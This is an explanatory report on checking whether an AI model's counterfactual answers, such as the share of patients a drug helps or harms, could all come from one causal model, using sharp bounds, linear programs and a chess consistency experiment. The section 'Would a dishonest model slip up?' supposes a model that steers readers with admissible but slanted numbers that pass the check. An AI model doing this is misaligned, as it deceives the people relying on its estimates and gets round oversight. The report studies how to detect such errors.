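# Testing whether one causal model could produce all of an AI model's counterfactual answers

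## What the check tests, and what you need to know first

A counterfactual question is about what would have happened to the same case under a different action. For example, would this patient, who took the drug and recovered, have recovered without it? An AI model will usually give a number when asked for one, but nobody can look up the right number to check it. We can still test whether a single causal model of the situation could produce several of the AI model's answers together. If no causal model could, at least one of the answers is wrong.

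In an imaginary drug trial, 60 per cent of patients recover with the drug and 40 per cent recover without it. An AI model is asked what share of patients the drug helps, meaning those who would recover only if treated, and answers 30 per cent. It also answers 30 per cent when asked what share the drug harms, meaning those who would recover only if untreated. Either answer could be true on its own, but they cannot both be true, because the helped and the harmed would cancel out and the two recovery rates would be equal instead of 20 points apart.

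The conflict does not show which answer is wrong, because changing either one would resolve it. The answers would be consistent if the share harmed were 10 per cent instead of 30, or if the share helped were 50 per cent instead of 30.

### Why nobody observes the answer

*Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl 2013, originally from 1994) interprets "if it were A, then B" to mean that B would hold if an action from outside the system forced A to be true. In the drug example, the action is giving the patient the pill or withholding it, while everything else about the patient stays as it was. The paper's intended applications were fault diagnosis, planning and legal liability.

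The answer to a counterfactual question can't be observed. A patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so only one of the two outcomes happens. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and Suzuki (2025) gives a recent account of it for epidemiologists in *Unraveling Causality*. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) points out that waiting doesn't help. Neither outcome is known before treatment and only one is known afterwards, so the difference between them remains unknown.

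A randomised trial avoids the problem only for averages. The trial assigns the drug at random, so any other differences between the two groups are due to chance, and each group's recovery rate estimates what the rate would be if everyone received that treatment. But the share of patients helped depends on each patient's outcomes both with and without the drug, and the trial records only one of them.

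Some statisticians take this as a reason to choose treatments without counterfactuals, as *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* argues. Mueller and Pearl (2022) disagree in *Personalized Decision Making*. In one of their examples, 10 per cent of patients die in both arms of a trial. The drug may have no effect on who dies, or it may save 10 per cent of patients and kill another 10 per cent. A policy maker who counts deaths may not care which is true, but a patient considering the drug for pain relief cares a good deal. The check does not depend on who is right, since it applies wherever an AI model has already given the number and someone may rely on it.

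### Causal models and the four kinds of patient

The "causal model" in the check is a structural causal model, or SCM. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2022) defines an SCM by four parts. The first two are the observed variables and the unobserved variables, which stand for everything else. The third is a set of functions, one for each observed variable, which compute that variable from its direct causes and its own unobserved variable. The fourth is a probability distribution over the unobserved variables.

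In the drug trial, the observed variables are treatment and recovery. The unobserved factor behind recovery covers everything else about a patient that matters, such as age, genes and how far the disease has progressed. Once that factor is fixed, the function gives a definite outcome for each treatment. To compute a counterfactual answer from an SCM, one first updates the distribution over the unobserved factors based on what actually happened, then sets the treatment to its other value, then computes the outcome. The patient is the same in the actual and imagined worlds in the sense that the unobserved factor keeps its value.

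Any number of things about a patient might matter, but when the treatment and the outcome are both yes/no, every patient belongs to one of four response types. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* traces this classification to a 1986 paper by Greenland and Robins. Suzuki lists the types as doomed, causal, preventive and immune. Those names suit a disease but sound odd for a recovery, where a "doomed" patient is one who always recovers, so this report calls the types always recovers, helped, harmed and never recovers, in the same order. A third treatment option would raise the number of types to eight.

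Nobody can observe a patient's type, but an SCM for this trial only has to specify the share of patients in each type, and several SCMs fit. The last three columns below show three of them, as percentages of all patients.

| Response type | With the drug | Without it | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recovers | recovers | recovers | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Helped | recovers | does not | 20 | 30 | 60 |
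| Harmed | does not | recovers | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Never recovers | does not | does not | 40 | 30 | 0 |

All three reproduce the trial exactly. The patients who recover on the drug are those who always recover plus those it helps, so these two shares add up to 60. The patients who recover without it are those who always recover plus those it would harm, so these add up to 40. Subtracting the second sum from the first cancels the patients who always recover, leaving helped minus harmed equal to 20. Every SCM that fits the trial satisfies this equation, so none can give 30 helped and 30 harmed.

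We can also use the table to answer the question about the patient who took the drug and got better. Either she would have recovered anyway or the drug helped her. Of the 60 patients like her, 20 recovered because of the drug in Model A, 30 in Model B and all 60 in Model C. Among treated patients who recovered, the share who would not have recovered untreated is called the probability of necessity (PN). The same trial results are consistent with a PN of a third, a half or one, depending on the model.

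Patients may not have fixed response types. The same patient in the same state, on the same drug, might recover on some occasions and not on others. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) studies models in which chance remains even after every hidden factor is fixed. It proves that, without further restrictions, these models and ordinary deterministic ones can produce exactly the same joint distributions of treatment, treated outcome and untreated outcome. In the drug example, the share of patients helped still exceeds the share harmed by 20 points. Suppose a patient recovers with probability *b* on the drug and *c* off it, and the two outcomes are independent once the patient's state is fixed. That patient adds *b*(1 − *c*) to the share helped and *c*(1 − *b*) to the share harmed. The difference is *b* − *c*, and its average over all patients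 is the trial's 20 points. We can therefore use response types in the calculation without claiming that patients really have them. The two kinds of model differ in the distributions they allow only when someone adds an assumption about the chances themselves, for example that no patient's chance of recovery is close to 0 or 1.

### The range that a trial leaves

Models A, B and C are three stops on one slide. Gresele and colleagues show that for a yes/no cause and outcome, with no hidden common cause, the data leave exactly one free number in the SCM. Let it be the share who always recover. It can sit anywhere between 0 and 40 per cent, and the other three shares follow from it. The share helped therefore runs from 20 to 60 per cent, and the share harmed from 0 to 40. These are sharp bounds, the narrowest range that the data and assumptions allow, because some model that fits the data reaches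 each end. (Here simple arithmetic is enough to find them; harder questions call for an optimisation.)

A bigger trial would not narrow the range. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that even unlimited data determine the share of patients harmed only in degenerate cases, where patients with the same recorded characteristics all have the same outcome under at least one of the treatments. In his example, half of a website's users click when shown the old page, and half click when shown the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have stopped everyone who used to click from clicking and led everyone else to start. According to *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023), people often fail to realise that even a randomised trial does not reveal the probability of benefit without strong, untestable assumptions.

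The data don't show the mechanism. In an example from Balke and Pearl, Bob goes to 90 per cent of the parties Ann attends and stays away from 90 per cent of those she misses. One evening both are absent, and we want to know how likely Bob would have been to come if Ann had. Two mechanisms fit the same attendance record but give different answers. If Bob occasionally misses a party because he is ill or has a paper to finish, the answer is 90 per cent. If he misses parties Ann attends only when he is angry with her, and then does the opposite of whatever she does, the answer is 100 per cent, because an angry Bob would have come that evening.

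An answer is admissible if it lies inside the sharp bounds for its own question. Both of the AI model's answers about the drug are admissible, so checking them one at a time would reveal no error. It would also give no reason to prefer the answer that 30 per cent were helped to an answer of 20 or 55 per cent.

### Checking answers without an answer key

The idea of testing answers against each other, where nobody can mark them singly, has a general form. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, wanted a way to evaluate AI systems on tasks where people cannot judge whether an answer is correct, either because the system is better than they are or because the truth is not yet known. They look for rules of the following shape. If the inputs *x*₁, *x*₂, … stand in a relation *P*, then the true answers must stand in a relation *Q*. A system *f*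 is consistent with the rule if

*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) ⇒ *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …)

holds for all inputs. People must be able to verify both relations; they need not know a single true answer. Suppose a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup. Then it ought to give Argentina at least 50 per cent for surviving the group stage, however good or bad the team is. When a system breaks such a rule, at least one of its answers is wrong, and the rule does not tell which.

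In the drug example, *P* is the condition that both questions concern the patients of this trial, where the rates were 60 and 40 per cent. *Q* is the equation that the first answer minus the second equals 20 points.

Fluri and colleagues mostly restrict themselves to rules that hold without exception. They favour what software testers call soundness (every violation is a real error) over completeness (the test finds every error). This is partly because proving that a system obeys a rule on every possible input is computationally hard for most rules, whereas one counterexample is enough to show that it doesn't. They acknowledge that the test can give false negatives, so a system that passes may still be wrong everywhere.

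Keeping the check sound takes more care with causal answers than with chess boards or football tournaments. The 20-point equation holds for the patients in the trial, at their true recovery rates. If the questions are about a different group of patients, or if the trial was small and its measured recovery rates of 60 and 40 percent are off by a few points, the AI model could give two correct answers that differ by 17 points. A check that required a difference of 20 would then report a false error.

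### The chess experiment of 2023

Chess was the obvious place to try this because engines had long been far stronger than people, but the rules of the game still provide a few equations that anyone can check their evaluations against. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that evaluates positions with a neural network and a tree search. It scores each position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a win). In the main experiment, each search covered 400 nodes, a setting they describe as superhuman.

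They used four rules. If a player has only one legal move, the position should be worth the same before and after that move. If the player makes the engine's recommended move, the value should stay about the same. If White and Black swap set-ups, the value for the player to move should not change. On a board without pawns or castling rights, direction has no meaning, so rotating or reflecting the board should not change the value. For the first three rules, they ran the engine on 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. Pawnless positions are rare in such games, so for the last rule they generated 200,000 at random, applied seven rotations and reflections to each, and recorded the largest disagreement.

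The table gives the share of positions in which two evaluations that ought to agree differed by more than the stated amount.

| Rule | Positions | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
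| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |

The left-hand figures deserve the least weight, although they look dramatic. A game becomes less uncertain as it goes on, so even a perfect evaluator's estimate would shift a little after a recommended move, and Fluri and colleagues do not count shifts of that size as failures. The large gaps are harder to explain this way. A difference of 0.5 is a quarter of the whole scale, and 0.09 per cent of 200,000 boards is about 180 boards. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but its estimate for Black fell to zero after that move.

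More search made the engine more consistent, but less than proportionally. Under the recommended-move rule, searching eight times as many nodes (3,200 instead of 400) cut the share of gaps above 0.05 by a factor of three, from 19.5 to 6.5 per cent, and the share above 0.25 by a factor of 6.6, from 0.2 to 0.03 per cent.

They then replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines positions and keeps those where the engine's evaluations are most inconsistent. They tested each method on 50,000 boards, with the engine set to 1,600 nodes. The genetic algorithm's largest gain was for gaps above 0.75, where it found nine times as many failures (0.09 per cent of boards against 0.01). That is only about 45 boards against 5, so the exact multiple means little; two repeat runs gave 0.2 and 0.08 per cent. For gaps above 0.05, the genetic algorithm found fewer failures than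 random sampling (8.9 per cent against 15.0), which makes sense because it selects for large errors. These results suggest that the choice of questions strongly affects what a consistency check finds.

Consistency is also different from strength. The experimenters tuned two versions of Stockfish, another top engine, to play about as well as Leela. The version with the older, hand-written evaluation broke the consistency rules less often, apparently because it searched far more positions to reach the same strength.

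Outside chess, the same paper also tests language models' forecasts and, in a small experiment, bail decisions. GPT-3.5-turbo, a long-superseded model, judged 1,560 real suspects, along with altered versions of each whose criminal record was plainly better or worse. In 78 cases it refused bail on the real record but granted it when the record was made worse. Most of these suspects' cases have no agreed right answer, but we can tell that the model made a mistake without one.

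### Would a dishonest model slip up?

Fluri and colleagues hope that consistency tests could also expose dishonest answers. Their stated assumption is that it is easier to give consistent answers when telling the truth. Cross-examination relies on the same idea, since a witness with an invented alibi has to keep track of made-up details, such as the restaurant, the bill and the weather, instead of remembering real ones.

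The assumption looks weak for counterfactual numbers. An AI model trained to put patients off the drug can answer 60 per cent helped and 40 per cent harmed, which sounds alarming but matches Model C. One trained to promote the drug can answer 20 and 0. Both pass the two-question check, because every answer in the range is consistent with the trial, and keeping a false answer consistent takes a single subtraction. From here on, "steering" means reporting an admissible answer for its effect on the reader instead of the AI model's best estimate. The check catches an AI model only when its answers contradict the trial's result, so a model that avoids this can steer as far as the range allows. Whether a longer list of questions makes steering harder depends on how tightly their answers constrain one another.

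### What goes in and what comes out

Most existing tests of counterfactual reasoning in language models have an answer key. *CounterBench* (2025) takes its questions from an SCM that the testers wrote down, so each has a correct yes or no answer. *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (2024) likewise defines consistency as a low error rate against a known SCM. *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (2024) also counts mistakes against known answers, but it is closer to the present problem because it separates correctness from causal consistency. Language models with the same average error rate can imply very different probabilities of necessity, depending on whether their factual and counterfactual mistakes fall on the same cases. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) proposes a related check called "double counterfactual consistency", which does not appear to search for one SCM that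 could produce many answers.

The most similar method was developed for simulators of patients. *Same Predictions, Different Harms* (Qi and Xiong, 2026) describes two simulators that agree on every predicted risk under each treatment, while one implies that switching treatment harms nobody and the other that it harms a third of patients. The paper also shows that working out the worst case separately for each pair of health states may give a set of worst cases that no single mechanism could produce. The two answers of 30 per cent have the same problem in a simpler setting. However, the paper's audit looks inside the simulator, which isn't possible here because only the language model's answers are available. No published study seems to have run the whole test on a language model's numerical answers to bounded questions of this kind, so this account draws on work about causal bounds and on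 consistency checks from elsewhere.

The test takes three inputs: the data, with any assumptions the tester makes about how they arose (for the drug, two recovery rates and random assignment); a list of counterfactual questions about the same population; and the AI model's answer to each question, as a single number. The first output is a verdict on whether the answers are jointly coherent, meaning that one SCM compatible with the data could produce all of them. The second is the remaining freedom, which measures how far the answers could change and still pass. If the AI model answered 30 per cent helped and 10 per cent harmed, the answers would pass. The freedom would be 40 points, because the first answer could be anything from 20 to 60 per cent as long as the second changed by the same amount.

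## Work out the range each single answer may take

Before testing an AI model's answers together, we need to calculate the range each answer may take on its own. An answer outside its range is wrong whatever the other answers are. Economists and statisticians call this calculation partial identification, because the data narrow the answer down without determining it exactly.

### What the trial alone allows

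In the imaginary drug trial, the recovery rates of 60 and 40 per cent leave one free number, the share *a* of patients who always recover. The share helped is 0.6 − *a* and the share harmed is 0.4 − *a*. No share can be negative, so *a* lies between 0 and 0.4. The share helped therefore lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and the share harmed between 0 and 0.4.

These ranges are sharp, meaning that every model that fits the data gives a value inside the range, and each end of the range is the value given by some model that fits the data. Proofs of sharpness often treat these two parts separately, as Shu and Li (2026) do in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*. Here, the first part holds because shares can't be negative. The second holds because Models A and C in the earlier table reach the two ends, with *a* = 0.4 and *a* = 0.

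The first part means that a tester can be certain an answer of "15 per cent helped" is wrong, provided the trial's rates are right. The second part means that nobody can narrow the range without new data or a new assumption, however cleverly they analyse the existing data. A range can also be valid without being sharp (0 to 100 per cent is valid for any share). A tester who uses such a range will never reject a correct answer but will accept some impossible ones.

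### Patients who chose for themselves

The share helped concerns all patients. Two other common questions concern patients whose outcome we already know. The probability of necessity (PN) came up earlier, and the probability of sufficiency (PS) is its mirror image for untreated patients:

PN = P(would not recover untreated | took the drug and recovered)

PS = P(would recover if treated | did not take the drug and did not recover)

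PNS = P(would recover if treated and would not recover untreated)

PNS stands for "probability of necessity and sufficiency", and it is the share helped under its technical name.

For patients inside the trial, we could work out a range for PN from the trial alone, because chance decided who took the drug. But people usually ask about patients who decided for themselves, and for them the trial alone can't rule out any value of PN between 0 and 1. PN would be 0 if the only people who chose the drug were those who would have recovered anyway, and 1 if the only people who chose it were those it helps.

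So we also need to know who takes the drug in ordinary life and how they fare. Suppose a survey of the same population finds the following shares of all patients (invented, like the trial's rates).

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Did not take it | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Tian and Pearl (2013, originally from 2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived sharp bounds for all three quantities from a trial and a survey together. Write *r*₁ for the trial's recovery rate with the drug (0.6), *r*₀ for its rate without the drug (0.4), and *r* for the survey's overall recovery rate (0.5). Label the survey's cells TR (took it, recovered), TN (took it, did not recover), UR (untreated, recovered) and UN (untreated, did not recover). The bounds are:

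max(0, *r*₁ − *r*₀, *r* − *r*₀, *r*₁ − *r*) ≤ PNS ≤ min(*r*₁, 1 − *r*₀, TR + UN, *r*₁ − *r*₀ + TN + UR)

max(0, (*r* − *r*₀)/TR) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − *r*₀ − UN)/TR)

max(0, (*r*₁ − *r*)/UN) ≤ PS ≤ min(1, (*r*₁ − TR)/UN)

For PNS, the four terms on the left are 0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and all four on the right equal 0.6, so the range is 0.2 to 0.6. For PN, the lower bound is 0.1/0.3, or one third, and the upper bound is 0.3/0.3, or 1. PS has the same bounds as PN.

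The lower bound on PN can be worked out without the formula. If nobody took the drug, 40 per cent of patients would recover. In the survey, 20 per cent of all patients recovered without taking it, so another 20 per cent must have taken it but would have recovered without it. Since 30 per cent of all patients took the drug and recovered, at least a third of that group would not have recovered without it.

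The next table shows what each source of evidence contributes.

| Evidence | PNS | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial alone | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Survey alone | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Both | 0.2 to 0.6 | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 to 1 |

Neither the trial nor the survey narrows PN or PS by itself, but together they rule out the bottom third of each range. The survey doesn't narrow the trial's range for PNS, because people in both recover at the same rates, 60 per cent with the drug and 40 per cent without. Shu and Li explain that survey data help with a question like PNS only when people's choice of treatment depends on their response type.

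When the survey and trial rates agree like this, the lower bound on PN is 1 − 1/r, where r is the ratio of the two recovery rates. A ratio of 1.5 gives a bound of one third, and a ratio of 2 gives one half. Tian and Pearl point out that courts have often held an exposure responsible for an illness only if it more than doubles the risk. They call this rule conservative because PN must exceed one half when the ratio exceeds 2, but can also exceed one half when the ratio is lower. At a ratio of 1.5, for example, a claimant would lose even though PN could be as high as 1.

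### Turning the question into a linear program

The formulas come from a general method that also works for questions without a ready-made formula. The first step is to list every combination of a response type and a treatment actually taken. The drug example has four types and two treatments, so there are eight combinations, each with an unknown share. The second step is to write each number in the data as a sum of these shares. The last step is to find the smallest and largest values of the target that these equations allow, with no share below zero. Everything in the problem is a sum, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve.

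The drug example is small enough to solve by hand. The four survey cells and two trial rates give six equations for eight unknowns, so two unknowns are free. Let *s* be the share of all patients who took the drug and recovered because of it, and *t* the share who didn't take it but would have recovered because of it.

| Response type | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Always recovers | 0.3 − *s* | 0.3 − *t* |
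| Helped | *s* | *t* |
| Harmed | *s* − 0.1 | *t* − 0.1 |
| Never recovers | 0.3 − *s* | 0.3 − *t* |

No entry can be negative, so *s* and *t* must each lie between 0.1 and 0.3. PN is *s*/0.3, PS is *t*/0.3 and PNS is *s* + *t*, which gives the same three ranges as the formulas.

A tester might also assume that nothing influences both who takes the drug and who recovers. Then the two columns must match, so *s* equals *t*. Tian and Pearl prove that this assumption leaves all three ranges unchanged. It does relate the three quantities to each other, but we can see this only when we test several answers together.

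In a linear program, the smallest and largest values occur at corners of the allowed region. Here the region is a square with *s* along one side and *t* along the other, and PNS takes its extreme values at two opposite corners. Tian and Pearl found their formulas with a program by Balke that algebraically enumerates the corners of a companion problem called the dual. Each bound is therefore the largest or smallest of a short list of expressions. Testers need not write this software themselves, because Maringgele (2025), in *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals*, collected several bounding methods, including Tian and Pearl's, in an open-source Python package.

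### All the evidence belongs in one program

Leaving out evidence can only widen a range or leave it unchanged. An example with the same trial but a different invented survey shows how much it can matter. Half of the patients still take the drug, but 45 per cent of all patients take it and recover, 5 per cent take it and don't recover, 35 per cent recover without it, and 15 per cent neither take it nor recover.

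The trial alone still gives 0.2 to 0.6 for the share helped, and the new survey alone gives 0 to 0.6. Together they give 0.4 to 0.6. The trial shows that 40 per cent of patients would recover untreated. In the survey, 35 per cent of all patients recovered without taking the drug, so at most 5 per cent took it and would have recovered anyway. Since 45 per cent took it and recovered, at least 40 per cent recovered because of it.

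A tester who worked out the two ranges separately and kept their overlap would get 0.2 to 0.6 and miss this. The AI model's answer that 30 per cent were helped would then pass, though no causal model that fits both the trial and the survey could produce it. The trial and survey data therefore have to go into the same program.

Data on patients' background characteristics can also narrow the range. In *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, Xie and Li (2026) simulated 1,000 sets of trial and survey data for each number of characteristics from one to six. Adding data on one characteristic cut the average width of the PNS range from 0.21 to 0.16. With six, the average width fell from 0.40 to 0.32, and the range narrowed in 996 of the 1,000 cases. The data on each characteristic could come separately, without a table classifying patients by all six at once.

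Evidence can be safely combined only if it all describes the same population. Tian and Pearl's bounds imply, from the first survey alone, that between 30 and 80 per cent of patients would recover if everyone took the drug. If a trial reported 85 per cent, no causal model could fit both sources, so the program would have no solution, regardless of the AI model's answers.

### More than two treatments or outcomes

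The number of unknown shares grows quickly. With *n* possible treatments and *n* possible outcomes, there are *n*ⁿ response types and *n*ⁿ × *n* unknown shares. There are 81 shares for three treatments and three outcomes, 15,625 for five of each, and 100 billion for ten of each.

*Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (Shu, Wang and Li, 2025) derives formulas that avoid this list. In its made-up example, patients with high blood pressure can receive one of three treatments and have a poor, moderate or good outcome. The formulas bound the share of patients who would do well on Treatment 1, poorly on Treatment 2 and moderately on Treatment 3. In a trial, 77 per cent did well on Treatment 1, 90 per cent did poorly on Treatment 2 and 74 per cent did moderately on Treatment 3. From these rates alone, the share with all three responses could be anywhere from 41 to 74 per cent. Adding a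 survey of 900 patients who chose their own treatment narrows the range to between 50.9 and 58.8 per cent.

Counting patients explains both ends of the range. A surveyed patient can have the pattern only if the one outcome we observed for them matches it. The outcome matches for 1 patient on Treatment 1, 45 on Treatment 2 and 483 on Treatment 3, a total of 529 of the 900 (58.8 per cent).

The lower end of the range depends on how many of the 483 patients who did moderately on Treatment 3 could lack the rest of the pattern. The trial implies that 207 of every 900 patients would not do well on Treatment 1. In the survey, 199 patients took Treatment 1 and did not do well, which leaves 8 among those who took another treatment. A similar count for Treatment 2 leaves 17 who would not do poorly on it. Even if all 25 were among the 483, 458 patients, or 50.9 per cent of the 900, would still have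 the full pattern.

An older method gave 42.8 to 58.8 per cent for the same data. That range is valid but wider than necessary, so a tester using it would accept an answer of 45 per cent, which no causal model can produce. The new formulas usually help less than this example suggests. In 10,000 random cases with three treatments and three outcomes, Shu and colleagues found a narrower range in 1,737, and the average width fell only from 0.169 to 0.166.

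Published bounds are worth recalculating before use. The same paper has another example, about students and levels of academic support, in which the last step divides 0.0125 by 436/1,200. The paper gives the result as 0.344, but it is 0.034. A tester who used the printed figure as the lower bound would reject an answer of 0.2, which the data allow.

In 2025 the formulas had been proved valid for any number of treatments and outcomes, but their sharpness had only been checked numerically, for three and four values. Shu and Li have since proved that they are sharp in general. They also show that 2ᵏ × *n* unknowns are enough for a pattern that specifies the outcomes of *k* of *n* treatments, so a pattern over three of ten treatments needs 80 unknowns instead of 100 billion. They warn that one of the upper bounds fails if a user counts the same treatment twice, which the 2025 formula doesn't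 explicitly rule out.

### Questions without a full causal diagram

Many questions involve more variables than a treatment and an outcome. Researchers usually record what they know about how the variables are related in a causal diagram, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Often nobody knows the whole diagram, but a question about what *Y* would have been under a different *X* already assumes that *X* comes before *Y*. In *Partial Identification Under Causal Orders by Linear Programming*, Rossetto and Antonucci (2026) show that this order is enough to set up a linear program, and they prove that the resulting bounds are sharp if one assumes nothing more. They also merge unknowns that play the same role in the data and the question.

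One test of the method used a well-known dataset on graduate admissions at Berkeley, with each applicant's sex, department and admission decision. The question was how much the chance of admission would change if a male applicant were female but still applied to the department he would have chosen as a man. Merging reduced the program from 294,912 unknowns to 60. The range ran from −0.691 to 0.688, so the order and the data don't determine whether the effect is positive or negative. Adding a standard set of assumptions from fairness research gives a single value, 0.043, and nearly all of that precision comes from the assumptions.

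The same example shows why a tester should bound the whole target at once. The effect is a sum of six terms, one for each department, minus a baseline admission rate. If we bound these seven pieces separately and combine the extremes, the upper end comes to about 2.3, but a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1. This happens because the pieces can't all take their extreme values in the same model.

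Assumptions about the diagram can narrow a range as much as data can. In a trial of a cholesterol treatment, Rossetto and Antonucci bounded the treatment's direct effect when an intermediate variable is held at one level. Assuming only the order of the variables, they got a range of −0.599 to 0.694. When they also assumed that treatment shared no hidden causes with the other two variables, as one expects in a randomised trial, the range shrank to −0.200 to 0.385.

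### When the problem stops being linear

That extra assumption kept the program linear because the data show how many patients received each treatment. A linear program can't handle a diagram with two unobserved factors that are assumed to be independent, because the probability that both take particular values is then the product of two unknowns.

Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, deal with this case in two steps, first proving that when every observed variable has finitely many values, we can replace each unobserved factor with one that has finitely many states without losing any counterfactual distribution the diagram allows. The number of states depends on how many functions could connect the variables. Suppose *Z*, *X* and *Y* are yes/no variables, *Z* affects *X*, and *X* affects *Y*. One unobserved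 factor affects *Z* and *Y*, and another affects *X* and *Y*. There are 2 possible values for *Z*, 4 functions from *Z* to *X* and 4 from *X* to *Y*, so each factor needs 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 states.

They then write every probability in the data, and the target, as a sum of products:

P(event) = Σ P(*u*₁) P(*u*₂), over all pairs of states (*u*₁, *u*₂) that produce the event.

Minimising and maximising such a target is a polynomial program. Zhang and colleagues prove that its solutions are sharp bounds. Finding these bounds may take exponential time in the worst case, so Zhang and colleagues also developed a random-sampling method to approximate them.

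Multiplying probabilities can also leave gaps inside a range. Suppose patients may have fault A, fault B, both or neither, and the two faults occur independently. A test counts the faults but can't tell which is which. In this invented population, 16 per cent have none, 68 per cent have one and 16 per cent have both. A new drug, which nobody has taken yet, would repair fault A. It would help either 20 or 80 per cent of patients, and no share between those two fits the test results.

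Let *p* be the share with fault A and *q* the share with fault B. Because the faults are independent, *pq* = 0.16. The average number of faults is 1, so *p* + *q* = 1. The only solutions are *p* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.8. These are the sharp bounds on *p*, but no value between them is possible. An answer of 0.5, for example, would require 25 per cent of patients to have both faults, rather than 16.

The range has no gaps when the problem is linear. If one set of shares fits the data and gives 0.2, and another fits and gives 0.6, then a population made up half of each also fits and gives 0.4. Mixing the two solutions for the faults doesn't work, because the faults would no longer be independent in the mixed population. When the problem isn't linear, an answer between the two ends may still be impossible, so the tester has to fix the target at the AI model's answer and check whether any causal model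 still fits.

Approximate methods can also produce too narrow a range, which would make the tester reject correct answers. Xie and Li note that independence constraints make their program nonconvex once they include a variable that lies between treatment and outcome. A solver may then stop at a value that is the best nearby but not the best overall. If the exact range can't be computed, a range known to be too wide is safer.

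A recent alternative replaces the separate calculation for each question with a neural network. In *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, Bellot and Dhir (2026) train a network on simulated causal models to take a dataset and return a probability distribution over possible answers. They prove that, if the network has enough capacity, the values it gives any probability converge to the true set of possible values as the dataset grows. Their experiments covered only systems of two yes/no variables, for which exact formulas already exist. With 10 data points, the network's ranges contained the true range 99 per cent of the time and had an average width of 0.70. Ranges from the sampling method of Zhang and colleagues always contained the true range and had an average width of 0.92. With 400 data points, the average width was 0.63 for both methods, but the network took 25 milliseconds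 and the sampler about 1.5 seconds. The distribution's shape inside the range depends partly on which causal models the researchers chose to simulate, so a tester shouldn't prefer an answer because it lies near the peak.

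## Choose questions whose answers constrain one another

When every answer lies inside its own range, a joint test can only catch conflicts between answers. Some lists of questions can never produce a conflict. In the drug example, this is true of the questions about the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS). Given the trial and the first survey, PN and PS can each be anywhere from one third to 1, and every pair of values in those ranges is possible. An AI model could draw both answers at random from that range and pass the joint test every time.

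This happens because PN is about patients who took the drug, while PS is about patients who didn't. The trial doesn't connect them either, because its recovery rate without the drug constrains only PN, and its recovery rate with the drug constrains only PS. In the linear program, PN depends only on *s*, PS depends only on *t*, and no equation contains both *s* and *t*.

*Does Reasoning Emerge?* uses this same pair to grade language models, but it compares their answers with known true values. For the effect of being divisible by 3 on being divisible by 6, the true PN is 1 and the true PS is 0.5. The answers of the 2023 model GPT-4 came to 0.984 and 0.505. Comparing those two numbers with each other would have been no use without the true values.

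### Adding a third question

The share helped (PNS) connects PN and PS. Every patient whom the drug helps either took it and recovered, or went without it and didn't recover. Tian and Pearl therefore write

PNS = TR × PN + UN × PS,

where TR and UN are the survey's shares for those two groups. Both are 0.3 in the first survey, so PNS = 0.3 PN + 0.3 PS.

Suppose the AI model answers 0.5 for PN, 0.5 for PS and 0.4 for PNS. Each answer is admissible, and any two are compatible. For example, PN could be 0.5 and PNS 0.4 if PS were 0.83. But the three can't all be correct, because the first two imply a PNS of 0.3.

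The assumption that nothing influences both who takes the drug and who recovers also connects PN and PS, because it makes *s* equal *t*. Tian and Pearl show that PN must then equal PNS divided by the recovery rate of treated patients, and PS must equal PNS divided by the non-recovery rate of untreated patients. Both rates are 0.6 here, so PN and PS must be equal, and the answers 0.4 and 0.9 now fail. But the data can't confirm the assumption, because *s* and *t* can differ even when the trial and the survey show the same recovery rates, as they do here. If the answers fail only under the assumption, the assumption may be wrong rather than the answers.

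### Three treatments

The next example isolates the links between answers. In an imaginary trial of three treatments, A, B and C, half the patients recover on each. For each pair of treatments, the tester asks the AI model what share of patients would have different outcomes on the two. Let *x* be the answer for A and B, *y* the answer for B and C, and *z* the answer for A and C.

Any one of these answers can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, so no single answer can be wrong by itself here. If the same half of patients recovers on A and on B, *x* is 0, and if A works for exactly the patients on whom B fails, *x* is 1. With recovery rates of 60 and 40 per cent, *x* would have to be at least 0.2.

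Three yes/no outcomes give eight response types. We can sort them by which treatment, if any, is the odd one out.

| Outcomes on A, B, C | Odd one out | Share of patients | A and B differ | B and C differ | A and C differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes or no, no, no | none | *n* | no | no | no |
| yes, no, no or no, yes, yes | A | *a* | yes | no | yes |
| no, yes, no or yes, no, yes | B | *b* | yes | yes | no |
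| no, no, yes or yes, yes, no | C | *c* | no | yes | yes |

Reading down the columns gives *x* = *a* + *b*, *y* = *b* + *c* and *z* = *a* + *c*. The four shares also add up to 1. Solving for the shares gives:

*a* = (*x* + *z* − *y*)/2

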